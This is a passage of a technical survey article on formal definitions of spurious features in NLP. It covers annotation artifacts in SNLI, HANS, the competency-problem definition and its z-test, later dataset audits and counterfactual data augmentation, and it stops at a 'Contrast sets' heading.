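# Formal definitions of spurious features and competency-based evaluation of language models

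## Dataset artifacts and the question of which correlations are spurious

Informally, a spurious correlation in language data is a link between a feature of a text and its label that helps a model on the data at hand but that nobody should rely on. A feature is any property of an input that one can check, such as the presence of a word or the number of words that two sentences share. The label is the correct output for that input, such as "positive" or "contradiction". In the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing showed that models could score well on tests of language understanding by exploiting such links, with little of the ability the tests were meant to measure. Some researchers then tried to define exactly which features are spurious for a task. Others replaced the single test score with separate tests of individual linguistic abilities, such as handling negation.

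Much of the debate concerns two tasks. In sentiment classification, a model receives a text, often a review, and labels the attitude it expresses. The label for *the pizza was amazing* is "positive". In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that there are at least three people on the dock, contradicts the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, and is neutral on whether she sells them to provide for her family.

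Developers usually collect one large set of labelled examples and hold out part of it as a test set. The model isn't trained on the held-out examples, so memorizing the training data doesn't help. But any correlation that comes from how people collected the data appears in both parts at about the same rate. Researchers call such a correlation an artifact. If "cat" tends to appear in examples labelled "contradiction" in the training set, it also does so in the test set, and a model that has learned only this correlation will label some test examples correctly. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) pointed out that scores on such a test set therefore overestimate the model's ability.

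### Guessing the label from half the input

The best-known artifacts come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015 with about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) read a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In 2018 several groups independently trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to perform, so the classifier should do no better than one that always outputs the most frequent label.

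A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can do far better than always guessing the most frequent label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with several genres of text, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network and got 69.00% on SNLI. Across SNLI and nine other datasets, this model beat the most frequent label on six. One of the six had been generated by a program from annotations made for another task, and there the model scored 86.57%,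 when the best published result for any system was 80.6%. On the other four datasets it did no better than the most frequent label, so an NLI dataset need not have this weakness, at least not in a form that this network could use. The largest gains came on datasets where crowd workers had been asked to write the hypotheses. Hypothesis-only baselines are still in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one on a pretrained transformer.

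Which words gave the labels away? The basic quantity here is a conditional probability, $p(l \mid w)$: the probability of label $l$ given that word $w$ is present. Poliak and colleagues estimated it by dividing the word's count under that label by its total count. Suppose that half of all reviews in some collection are positive, but that 90 of the 100 reviews containing "amazing" are. Then $p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing})$ is 0.9, against 0.5 overall. If the two figures were the same for every label, the word and the label would be independent, and the presence of the word would carry no information about the label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used, gives the departure from independence for one word and one label:

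$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

PMI is zero when word and label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. For "amazing" in the invented collection, it is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. A known defect, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) note in *Competency Problems*, is that a strict ranking by PMI would return words that occur only once in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts to push rare words down the list.

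The words at the top of their lists suggest which shortcuts the crowd workers took. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, since the easiest way to write something true is to make the premise vaguer. Modifiers and purpose clauses, which add plausible detail, were associated with neutral. Negation words were associated with contradiction, as were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed, since the sample answers included both "animals outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length was also associated with the label, as half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

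To test whether better models also exploit these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right ("easy") and pairs it had got wrong ("hard"), and ran three leading NLI models on both. The best model scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap is good evidence that the models rely on the cues. The hard score is a poor estimate of how well they would do without the cues, because the cues point to the wrong label on the hard pairs, and a model that gives them any weight loses accuracy there. Still, 72.7% is about twice what guessing among three labels would yield, so the models were making some use of the premise.

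### HANS: a test set on which the shortcut fails

Cues can also involve more than single words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models relied on the overlap between the two sentences, and built a challenge set (a test set designed to expose reliance on a particular cue) named HANS to test this. HANS targets three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The counts are from the MultiNLI training set, and each row's count includes the counts in the rows below.

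| Heuristic | Assumption | Pair on which it fails | Training pairs for | Training pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
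| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that learned from these counts alone would benefit from adopting all three rules. To distinguish use of the rules from real inference, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates per rule, half of which the rule gets right, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, and used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

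They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained network that was then the state of the art. BERT scored 84.1% on the ordinary test set. On HANS, all four models answered "entailment" nearly every time, so they were almost always right where the heuristic held, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it failed. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found the sentences hard, averaging 76%, while trained linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on the two labels (75% and 77%), so the heuristics do not explain their errors.

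To test whether the fault lay in the networks or in the data, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models with 30,000 HANS-like pairs added to the training set, about 8% of its original size. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, which suggests the data was at fault. Some of the gain may have come from memorizing templates, though. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT handled some of those types correctly but scored 0% on others.

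These results concern networks from 2016 to 2019, each of which had learned the task from one dataset. The question of what makes a correlation the wrong one to use has outlasted those networks, and neither experiment answers it. Everyone agrees that a model should not infer contradiction from "cat", but it is less obvious whether it should infer positive sentiment from "amazing" in a film review.

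### Confounding and intervention

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares the words "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence *the pizza was amazing*. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both words correlate with positive sentiment, and conditional probabilities alone don't show that these correlations differ in kind. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Also, replacing "pizza" usually preserves the label (*the movie was amazing* is still positive), while replacing "amazing" can flip it (*the pizza was greasy*).

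The terms for describing this come from the study of causation. A confounder is a third variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, although neither affects the other. The reviewers' taste is a confounder because it affects both what they write about and how they rate it. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The distribution of $Y$ after an intervention sets $X$ to $x$ is usually written $P(Y \mid do(X := x))$, while $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happened to be $x$. The two distributions differ for "pizza".

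A correlation without causation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky. Changing the tides would not change the brightness, but either can be used to predict the other fairly well as long as the phase of the moon drives both.

Newer systems have the problem as well. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies the causal notion to agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) that keep a memory of earlier tasks. On a set of simulated household tasks, one memory system raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 51.9% to 76.3%. It also raised the model's rate of reasoning from correlations due to an unrecorded common cause, from 7.3% to 61.8%. These two rates depend on a causal graph that the researchers derived largely from the order of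 the recorded steps, and a different graph would classify some correlations differently.

### What people have meant by "spurious"

The causal sense of "spurious" is the oldest in use. Eisenstein traces it to Herbert Simon's 1954 work, in which a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. Work on machine learning often starts from this sense and then moves away from it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, first describes spurious correlations as coincidental or confounded, but its formal definition supposes that each input comes with a "spurious attribute" that is not predictive of the label. This definition does not help a reader identify which attributes are spurious.

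Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three further senses of "spurious" in research on language. In the first, a feature is spurious if it correlates with a label for no apparent reason, as "cat" does with contradiction. They call this sense appealing but somewhat subjective. In the second, a feature is spurious if the correlation does not hold in new contexts. "Amazing" is not spurious in the first sense, since the word expresses approval, but it may be in the second, since negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. In the third, which comes from Gardner and colleagues, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a task that tests language understanding. They call a task without such correlations a competency problem.

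The name refers loosely to the distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, when haste or inattention may interfere. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*, and some answered that Jerry had played the violin. This is an error of performance and does not show that these readers do not know English. The hypothesis-only models are the reverse case, because they perform well without competence. Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent speaker knows "amazing" can occur in texts that are not positive, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They grant that the correlation is useful to anyone who only wants to sort film reviews.

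Bell and Wang sorted papers from machine learning more widely by their reason for objecting to a correlation. The four reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalize, a human would not use it, or it does harm. In the later journal version, which covers 287 papers, 44% appealed to generalization, 36% to relevance, 28% to harm and 18% to human-likeness, with some papers counted more than once. Only 4% used the causal sense. A correlation can be objectionable for one of the four reasons but not another. For example, mentions of minority groups correlate with abuse in online text, and the correlation is stable because these groups do attract abuse, but a filter that uses it will also block harmless posts in which people mention their own identity.

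Whether the correlation between "not" and contradiction is spurious depends on which sense of "spurious" is used. In the standard NLI training sets, "not" often occurs in contradictions, and a model may learn to output "contradiction" whenever the word is present. Negating a statement is the simplest way to contradict it, so Schwartz and Stanovsky list "not" among the features that one might call genuine. Whether the correlation generalizes depends on the new data. It would hold in another dataset for which people were asked to write contradictions, and fail in one where negation was equally common under every label. Relevance and human-likeness give a mixed answer, because a human reader certainly attends to "not", but only together with the premise. The harm-based sense doesn't apply until someone uses the model. In the every-word sense, "not" is as spurious as "cat". In the causal sense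 it is not spurious, because deleting it from *A woman is not taking money* reverses the sentence's meaning and so can change the label.

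## Competency problems: treating every single-word correlation as spurious

Gardner and colleagues put "not", "cat" and "amazing" in the same class, and their definition makes no reference to what the words mean. It represents a text by $d$ binary features $x_1, \ldots, x_d$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. The label $y$ is also 0 or 1. A task is a competency problem if

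$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In a task with more than two labels, all labels must be equally probable given the word, so in NLI each must have probability 1/3. Any departure from equal probability counts as spurious, whatever its cause.

Schwartz and Stanovsky give a toy dataset that meets the condition. Its four phrases are *very good* and *not bad*, labeled positive, and *very bad* and *not good*, labeled negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so no single word carries information about the label, but the two words in a phrase together determine it.

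### The argument from composition

Understanding a sentence requires combining many pieces of meaning. Gardner and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that each piece alone is largely uninformative about the meaning of the whole. They therefore argue that a model which associates "amazing" with positive labels has learned something "extra-linguistic". The association reflects which words people choose when they review films rather than how words combine to form meaning. This is harmless if the aim is only to sort reviews, but a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment has to control for it, because otherwise the machine can find the right label without combining the meanings of the words.

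The premise of this argument is weaker than the definition. A word can appear with either label and still make one more likely. For example, "amazing" may well occur in negative reviews but less often than in positive ones. Eisenstein disputes that composition implies individual words are uninformative. But the definition can also serve as a rule for building tests, which requires no assumption about natural language. If no word in a test carries information about the label, a model that relies on any one word scores 50%, so a higher score must come from something other than single-word cues.

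Even as a rule for tests, the condition does not prevent a model from beating chance with a list of words. In the toy dataset, a model that answers "negative" whenever it sees "not" or "bad" labels three of the four phrases correctly without understanding negation. The condition does block the usual way of learning such word lists. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up a weight for each word, would give every word a weight of zero on any dataset that meets the condition and has equally common labels.

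### Annotator bias as rejection sampling

Real datasets violate the competency condition. Gardner and colleagues argue that this is almost inevitable when people produce the data, because instructions prime crowd workers to use certain words and existing texts have their own patterns of word use. They model all these influences as rejection sampling from an unbiased distribution $p_u$ that meets the condition. A person draws an example from $p_u$. If it contains feature $x_i$ and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability $r_i$ and draws again, and otherwise keeps it. If $x_i$ is the word "amazing" and label 0 is "negative", a high $r_i$ keeps most negative reviews containing "amazing" out of the dataset.

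The aim is to find $p_b(y \mid x_i)$, the probability of label 1 given the feature in the resulting biased distribution (from here on, $y$ and $x_i$ are short for $y = 1$ and $x_i = 1$). Let $f_i$ be the probability of the feature under $p_u$. Half of the examples with the feature have label 1. The person can therefore end up with an example that has both the feature and label 1 in two ways. One is to draw it at once, with probability $f_i/2$. The other is to draw an example with the feature and label 0, reject it, and obtain the desired kind later. After a rejection the process starts afresh, so the probability of obtaining it later is again $p_b(y, x_i)$:

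$$p_b(y, x_i) = \frac{f_i}{2} + \frac{f_i r_i}{2}\, p_b(y, x_i), \quad\text{so}\quad p_b(y, x_i) = \frac{f_i}{2 - f_i r_i}.$$

For the probability of the feature with either label, one adds the case in which the person draws an example with label 0 and keeps it:

$$p_b(x_i) = \frac{f_i}{2} + \frac{f_i (1 - r_i)}{2} + \frac{f_i r_i}{2}\, p_b(x_i), \quad\text{so}\quad p_b(x_i) = \frac{2 f_i - f_i r_i}{2 - f_i r_i}.$$

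Dividing the first result by the second gives

$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}.$$

The formula does not depend on the frequency $f_i$, so a given rejection probability skews rare and common words equally. The formula follows from counting examples. Out of 200 unbiased examples with the word, 100 have each label. Rejection leaves the 100 positive examples and $100(1 - r_i)$ of the negative ones, so the positive share is $1/(2 - r_i)$. This is 0.5 when $r_i = 0$ and 1 when $r_i = 1$. If 90 of 100 reviews with "amazing" are positive, $r_i$ is about 0.89.

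In a dataset one observes a proportion $\hat p$ among the $n$ occurrences of the word. Each occurrence has label 1 with probability $p = 1/(2 - r_i)$, and the variance of such a proportion is $p(1-p)/n$, which comes to

$$\sigma^2_{\hat p} = \frac{1 - r_i}{(2 - r_i)^2\, n}.$$

Gardner and colleagues mistakenly square the fraction $(1 - r_i)/(2 - r_i)^2$ in their variance formula, in both the preprint and the published version. For an unbiased feature, this would give a variance of $1/(16n)$ instead of the correct $1/(4n)$. The error does not affect their conclusions, which depend only on the variance shrinking as $n$ grows. As it does, $\hat p$ converges to $1/(2 - r_i)$ rather than 0.5, so collecting more data in the same way does not remove an artifact.

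Gardner and colleagues offer rejection sampling only as a first approximation to the outcome of annotation, not as a theory of how annotators think. The model has a single rejection probability per feature and can only raise the proportion. If rejections can also lower it, biases can cancel, and Gardner and colleagues expect that the personal habits of many annotators would tend to cancel in this way. Habits that all the annotators share would not, and such habits can come from the instructions, which everyone who works on a dataset reads.

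### The z-test

The model leads to a statistical test. The null hypothesis (the assumption that the data may or may not give reason to reject) is that $r_i = 0$, so that the true proportion is $p_0 = 0.5$. The test statistic is

$$z^* = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0)/n}}.$$

It measures how many standard deviations the observed proportion lies above $p_0$, using the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. Gardner and colleagues say a feature has an artifact if this difference is statistically significant.

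Substituting $1/(2 - r)$ for $\hat p$ gives an expected $z^*$ of $\sqrt{n}\, r/(2 - r)$. If $r = 0.1$, one in ten negative examples with the word is missing, and the proportion is 0.526. The expected $z^*$ is then about 0.5 with 100 occurrences, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and 5.3 with 10,000.

The threshold for $z^*$ depends on how many words are tested. Testing 28,000 unbiased words at a significance level of 0.01 would flag about 280 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 0.01. For 28,000 words, this gives a threshold of about 4.96.

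| Rejection probability | Proportion with label 1 | Expected z at 100 occurrences | Expected z at 10,000 occurrences | Occurrences for an expected z of 4.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 974,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 3.3 | 33 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 8.2 | 82 | 37 |

The last column gives the point at which a word with the stated bias has roughly an even chance of crossing the threshold.

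### Words in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on every word in SNLI, with $p_0 = 1/3$ and a correction for its 28,000 vocabulary items. They found a very large number of significant deviations, many more than one would expect from a ranking by PMI. Because the labels in SNLI are balanced, PMI depends only on the conditional probability, so a PMI cutoff is the same for rare and common words. The z-test's threshold, however, falls as a word becomes more frequent. The test flags a word that occurs 100 times only if about 57% of its occurrences are under one label, but 34.1% is enough for a word that occurs 100,000 times.

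As a result, the test flags words that earlier lists of artifacts omitted. The two words with the highest $z^*$ for neutral were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there". Such words are often very frequent and only slightly skewed. Familiar cues such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are also above the threshold.

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, not the strength of the correlation itself. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, repeated the test on SNLI and counted words in the premise and the hypothesis separately. In hypotheses, "outside" scored 102.2 for entailment, while "sleeping" scored 92.9 and "nobody" 68.4 for contradiction. "Nobody" is close to a perfect predictor of contradiction, but it scores lower than "outside" because it is rarer. Even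 a word that occurred only in contradictions would need about 2,300 occurrences to reach 68.4. The results also depend on how words are counted. "There", which topped the earlier list for entailment, is not among the five highest features for that label in the later one.

The values are also somewhat inflated because Gardner and colleagues counted each appearance of a word separately, even within one example. The formula assumes independent draws, but appearances in the same example always share a label.

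### Verbs and prepositions in a treebank

The other dataset was the English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts annotated with grammatical structure. The task is to decide whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. In *We ate spaghetti with forks*, *with forks* attaches to the verb, while in *We ate spaghetti with meatballs*, *with meatballs* attaches to the noun. Gardner and colleagues extracted sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows a verb and its noun phrase and depends on one of the two. They used pairs of a verb and a preposition as features. For example, the pair "go" and "for" occurs with noun attachment in a sentence about "a great year for Fujairah", and with verb attachment in one about someone who went to a lounge "for dinner and drinks".

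Gardner and colleagues plotted the pairs that occur at least ten times and marked seven that also occur in a contrast set, a small test set made by editing treebank sentences. An overlapping group of researchers had made this set in 2020 and found that models were rarely right on all the edited versions of a sentence. Many of the marked pairs lie above or near the significance curve, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that relying on these pairs could explain the models' failures.

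This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from SNLI. Gardner and colleagues draw the curve in their plot at $z = 1.96$ without correcting for the number of pairs, so about one unbiased pair in forty would cross it by chance. At the threshold they used for SNLI, a pair with fewer than 25 occurrences could not count as an artifact even if it always had the same attachment. Their suggested explanation is also still a conjecture, because they analyzed only the data, not any parser's predictions.

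### Whether models rely on the flagged words

A significant correlation in the training data may not affect a model. To test whether it does, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to two pretrained networks, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset. They ran each word through the model twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round, and averaged the probability the model gave to a label. They considered only words that occur at least 20 times, and assigned each word to the label for which its $z^*$ was largest. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest $z^*$ and the 50 with the lowest.

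The network trained on SNLI gave entailment a mean probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For the network trained on RTE, the entailment gap was 2.2 points.

All four differences have the sign expected if the models had learned the correlations. Gardner and colleagues attribute the small value for RTE to its size, about a hundredth of the other dataset's. That is plausible, but the experiments also used a different network for each dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

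A harder problem is that nobody writes one-word premises. Gardner and colleagues chose these inputs because replacing high-scoring words with low-scoring ones in real sentences would have made most of the sentences nonsensical. They concede that the result may not fully reflect how a model treats the same words in context. A model forced to answer for "nobody" and an empty premise may fall back on what it learned about the word, but still use the premise when there is one. The drop in performance from easy to hard examples that Gururangan and colleagues measured in 2018 is better evidence of reliance on cues, since it comes from ordinary sentences. But it doesn't isolate individual words, so it doesn't show that slightly skewed words such as "for" do any harm.

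### Difficulties with the definition

Under the definition of an artifact, a word can be an artifact in a large dataset but not in a small one collected in the same way. Gardner and colleagues observed that many fewer words crossed the threshold in a random sample of 24% of SNLI. The workers' habits were the same in the sample, and only the power of the test had changed. As the dataset grows, the test becomes uninformative, because hardly any word of a natural language has exactly the same probability under every label, and enough data will expose any difference. It would be more useful to measure how large the difference is. A word with $r = 0.1$ provides about 0.002 bits of information about a binary label, whether it occurs a hundred times or a million.

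*Data Checklist* (2024) measures artifacts on this kind of scale using "usable information", the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that a given family of models can remove by using a feature. On a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, a hand-picked set of offensive words provided 0.563 bits. Dataset builders can use such measurements to decide which artifacts to address first, which they cannot do with only a list of several thousand significant words.

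Gardner and colleagues admit in a footnote that the choice of "simple feature" is "somewhat arbitrary". They consider single words an uncontroversial choice but allow that one might also want to control for more complex features, and their own treebank analysis uses pairs of words. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and even the output of a neural network trained on hypotheses alone. This last feature reaches a $z^*$ of over 420 for each label, about four times the value for "outside".

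Checking only words can miss shortcuts that occur in practice. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between language model answers, and most of those it found were structural, such as length thresholds and the number of list items. No list of words or word sequences can express these features.

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that the argument for treating single words as spurious applies equally to combinations of words. A model that memorized *very good* as positive would mislabel *not very good*, just as a model that relies on *good* alone would mislabel *not good*. If that makes *good* spurious, *very good* is spurious too. The same reasoning extends to three words and so on, up to the length of the longest text in the dataset, at which point a dataset free of spurious features contains nothing to learn. The definition is usable only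 because it stops at single words, and the argument from composition does not justify stopping there.

A footnote on the treebank results raises a problem for the definition. One of the most skewed pairs is "have" and "of", which nearly always goes with noun attachment. Gardner and colleagues say that this pair is not an artifact, since "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. They are surely right, because a parser that has learned this has learned some English. But their judgment depends on the reason for the correlation, and the definition was supposed to work without such reasons. In SNLI, every hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is a contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). Both word pairs almost determine the label, and it takes knowledge of English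 grammar and of crowd workers' habits to tell that the first correlation comes from the language and the second from the dataset.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) includes this distinction in its definition of an artifact, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but would not do so in the "true" distribution of the task. By this definition, "have" and "of" are not artifacts, because the correlation would exist in any sample of English. "Amazing" would not be an artifact either, if people who like a film really do use the word more often. But nobody can draw a sample from the true distribution, so there is nothing to test against. Gardner and colleagues can run a test only because they assume that the true distribution is uniform, and their results depend on that assumption. When the test flags a word, it shows that the proportion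 is not 1/2 or 1/3, but not that an annotator's bias is the cause.

### Later uses of the test

The test takes little computation, needs no model, and soon became a routine check. A course handout from UT Austin lists it as one way for students to analyse a dataset, alongside contrast sets and hypothesis-only models. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, applied it to its own vocabulary with the same significance level and a Bonferroni correction, ignoring words with fewer than 20 occurrences. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words. The paper concluded that these words do little harm because they are infrequent, but the test does not measure the size of the problem.

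Other papers have changed the statistic or the features. *No More Distractions* (2024) measures how far each word's distribution over all three labels in SNLI departs from uniform, instead of considering one label at a time. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) uses z-statistics to screen a dataset of financial texts, and adds the number and density of financial terms to the usual word and length features.

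Language models wrote the hypotheses in FinNLI, and the biased annotator in the rejection-sampling model need not be human. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined NLI hypotheses written by GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. In Llama's hypotheses, "cat" occurs 1,973 times, 90% of them under a single label. If the three labels are equally common, that gives a $z^*$ of about 53. Some stock phrases, such as "sitting on a bench", occur more than 10,000 times in the training sets from GPT-4 and Mistral. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained simple classifiers on only the 1 to 50 most informative words and found the machine-written hypotheses far easier to classify than those in SNLI. Words that gave away the label in one model's hypotheses also helped to classify the other models' hypotheses, so the models share some word-label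 correlations, and mixing their output would not cancel the bias.

More recent audits tend to measure how well a few features together predict the label, rather than test each word for a significant correlation with it. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which a model must choose between a true answer and a common falsehood. They trained a logistic regression classifier on six properties of the answer, including its length and number of negation words, without the question. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and 0.973 for HaluEval QA, a benchmark of hallucinated answers where false answers average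 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

An AUC, unlike a z-statistic, does not rise merely because the dataset is larger. The ideal behind it is still close to that of Gardner and colleagues, because logistic regression learns nothing if and only if no single feature differs on average between the labels. Namjoo and colleagues take a different view of which features are objectionable. They cite the competency paper as defining artifacts as predictive features that are irrelevant to the competence under test, which is a weaker claim than the original, since the original has no condition of relevance. They also hesitate over their strongest cue, negation, because many TruthfulQA questions concern misconceptions and an answer with a negation is often right for a good reason. They still hold that the right answers in a general test of truthfulness should not be so predictable from this cue.

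*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) audits ten sets of English scientific documents from six benchmarks for detecting machine-written text. Logistic regression on surface features that don't depend on content matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. On the sets of research preprints, the strongest cue was whitespace left over from how the human documents were collected. The audit counts this formatting as an artifact because it is a property of particular collection pipelines, not of machine-generated text. A blanket rule against single-word correlations would make little sense for this task, since the words a language model overuses may be what a detector ought to notice.

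## Removing word correlations by editing, filtering and balancing data

The z-test identifies words that correlate with a label, and the rejection model implies that collecting more examples in the same way will not remove these correlations. Researchers have therefore tried to fix their existing data. Some edited examples to change the label while keeping most of the words, and others deleted examples that were too easy for a model. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard both adding and deleting examples as forms of balancing, and they doubt that any amount of balancing can remove all spurious correlations and still leave something worth learning.

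### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, start from the causal sense of "spurious", in which a correlation is due to confounding. Such a correlation should break when someone changes a review's sentiment and nothing else. They had no program that could make these edits, so they paid crowd workers. Each worker rewrote a film review from IMDb, a standard sentiment dataset, to fit the opposite label. Workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, or changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. For NLI, they edited either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair to fit each of the two other labels, so every pair got four edited versions. The study cost $10,778 and yielded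 about 1,700 edited reviews and 6,700 edited sentence pairs for training. Researchers call the combination of original and edited examples counterfactually augmented data.

The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of two sentiment models on original and edited test reviews. The SVM is a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
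|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The last two rows have the same amount of data, so they make the fairest comparison. BERT lost 1.7 points on the originals and gained 9.0 on the edited reviews. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with how crowd workers edit, since BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test, and there the augmented data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

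On NLI, the edits weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A network trained only on hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI when they came from 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% when they came from the same number of augmented pairs. Editing the premise weakens the shortcut because the same hypothesis then occurs under all three labels.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether adding counterfactually edited examples to training data produces better models. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. On MultiNLI, which covers other genres of text, the augmented data did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than an equal amount of ordinary data. Edited examples repeat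 most of the original wording, and the augmented set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, paying for new examples is at least as good a use of the money. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, that reached a similar conclusion.

On one diagnostic set, models trained on the augmented pairs even did worse than models trained on either of the other two training sets. Every hypothesis in this diagnostic set ends with the words "and false is not true", which add a negation without changing the meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because inserting "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction.

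However, MultiNLI was collected in much the same way as SNLI, and hypothesis-only classifiers beat chance on it too. A model that has unlearned the hypothesis cues therefore loses information that still helps on MultiNLI. The result shows that minimal edits are a poor way to improve accuracy on MultiNLI, but it does not show whether they reduce reliance on the cues.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits were too simple, and had a language model rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than the hand-made edits did.

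### Contrast sets

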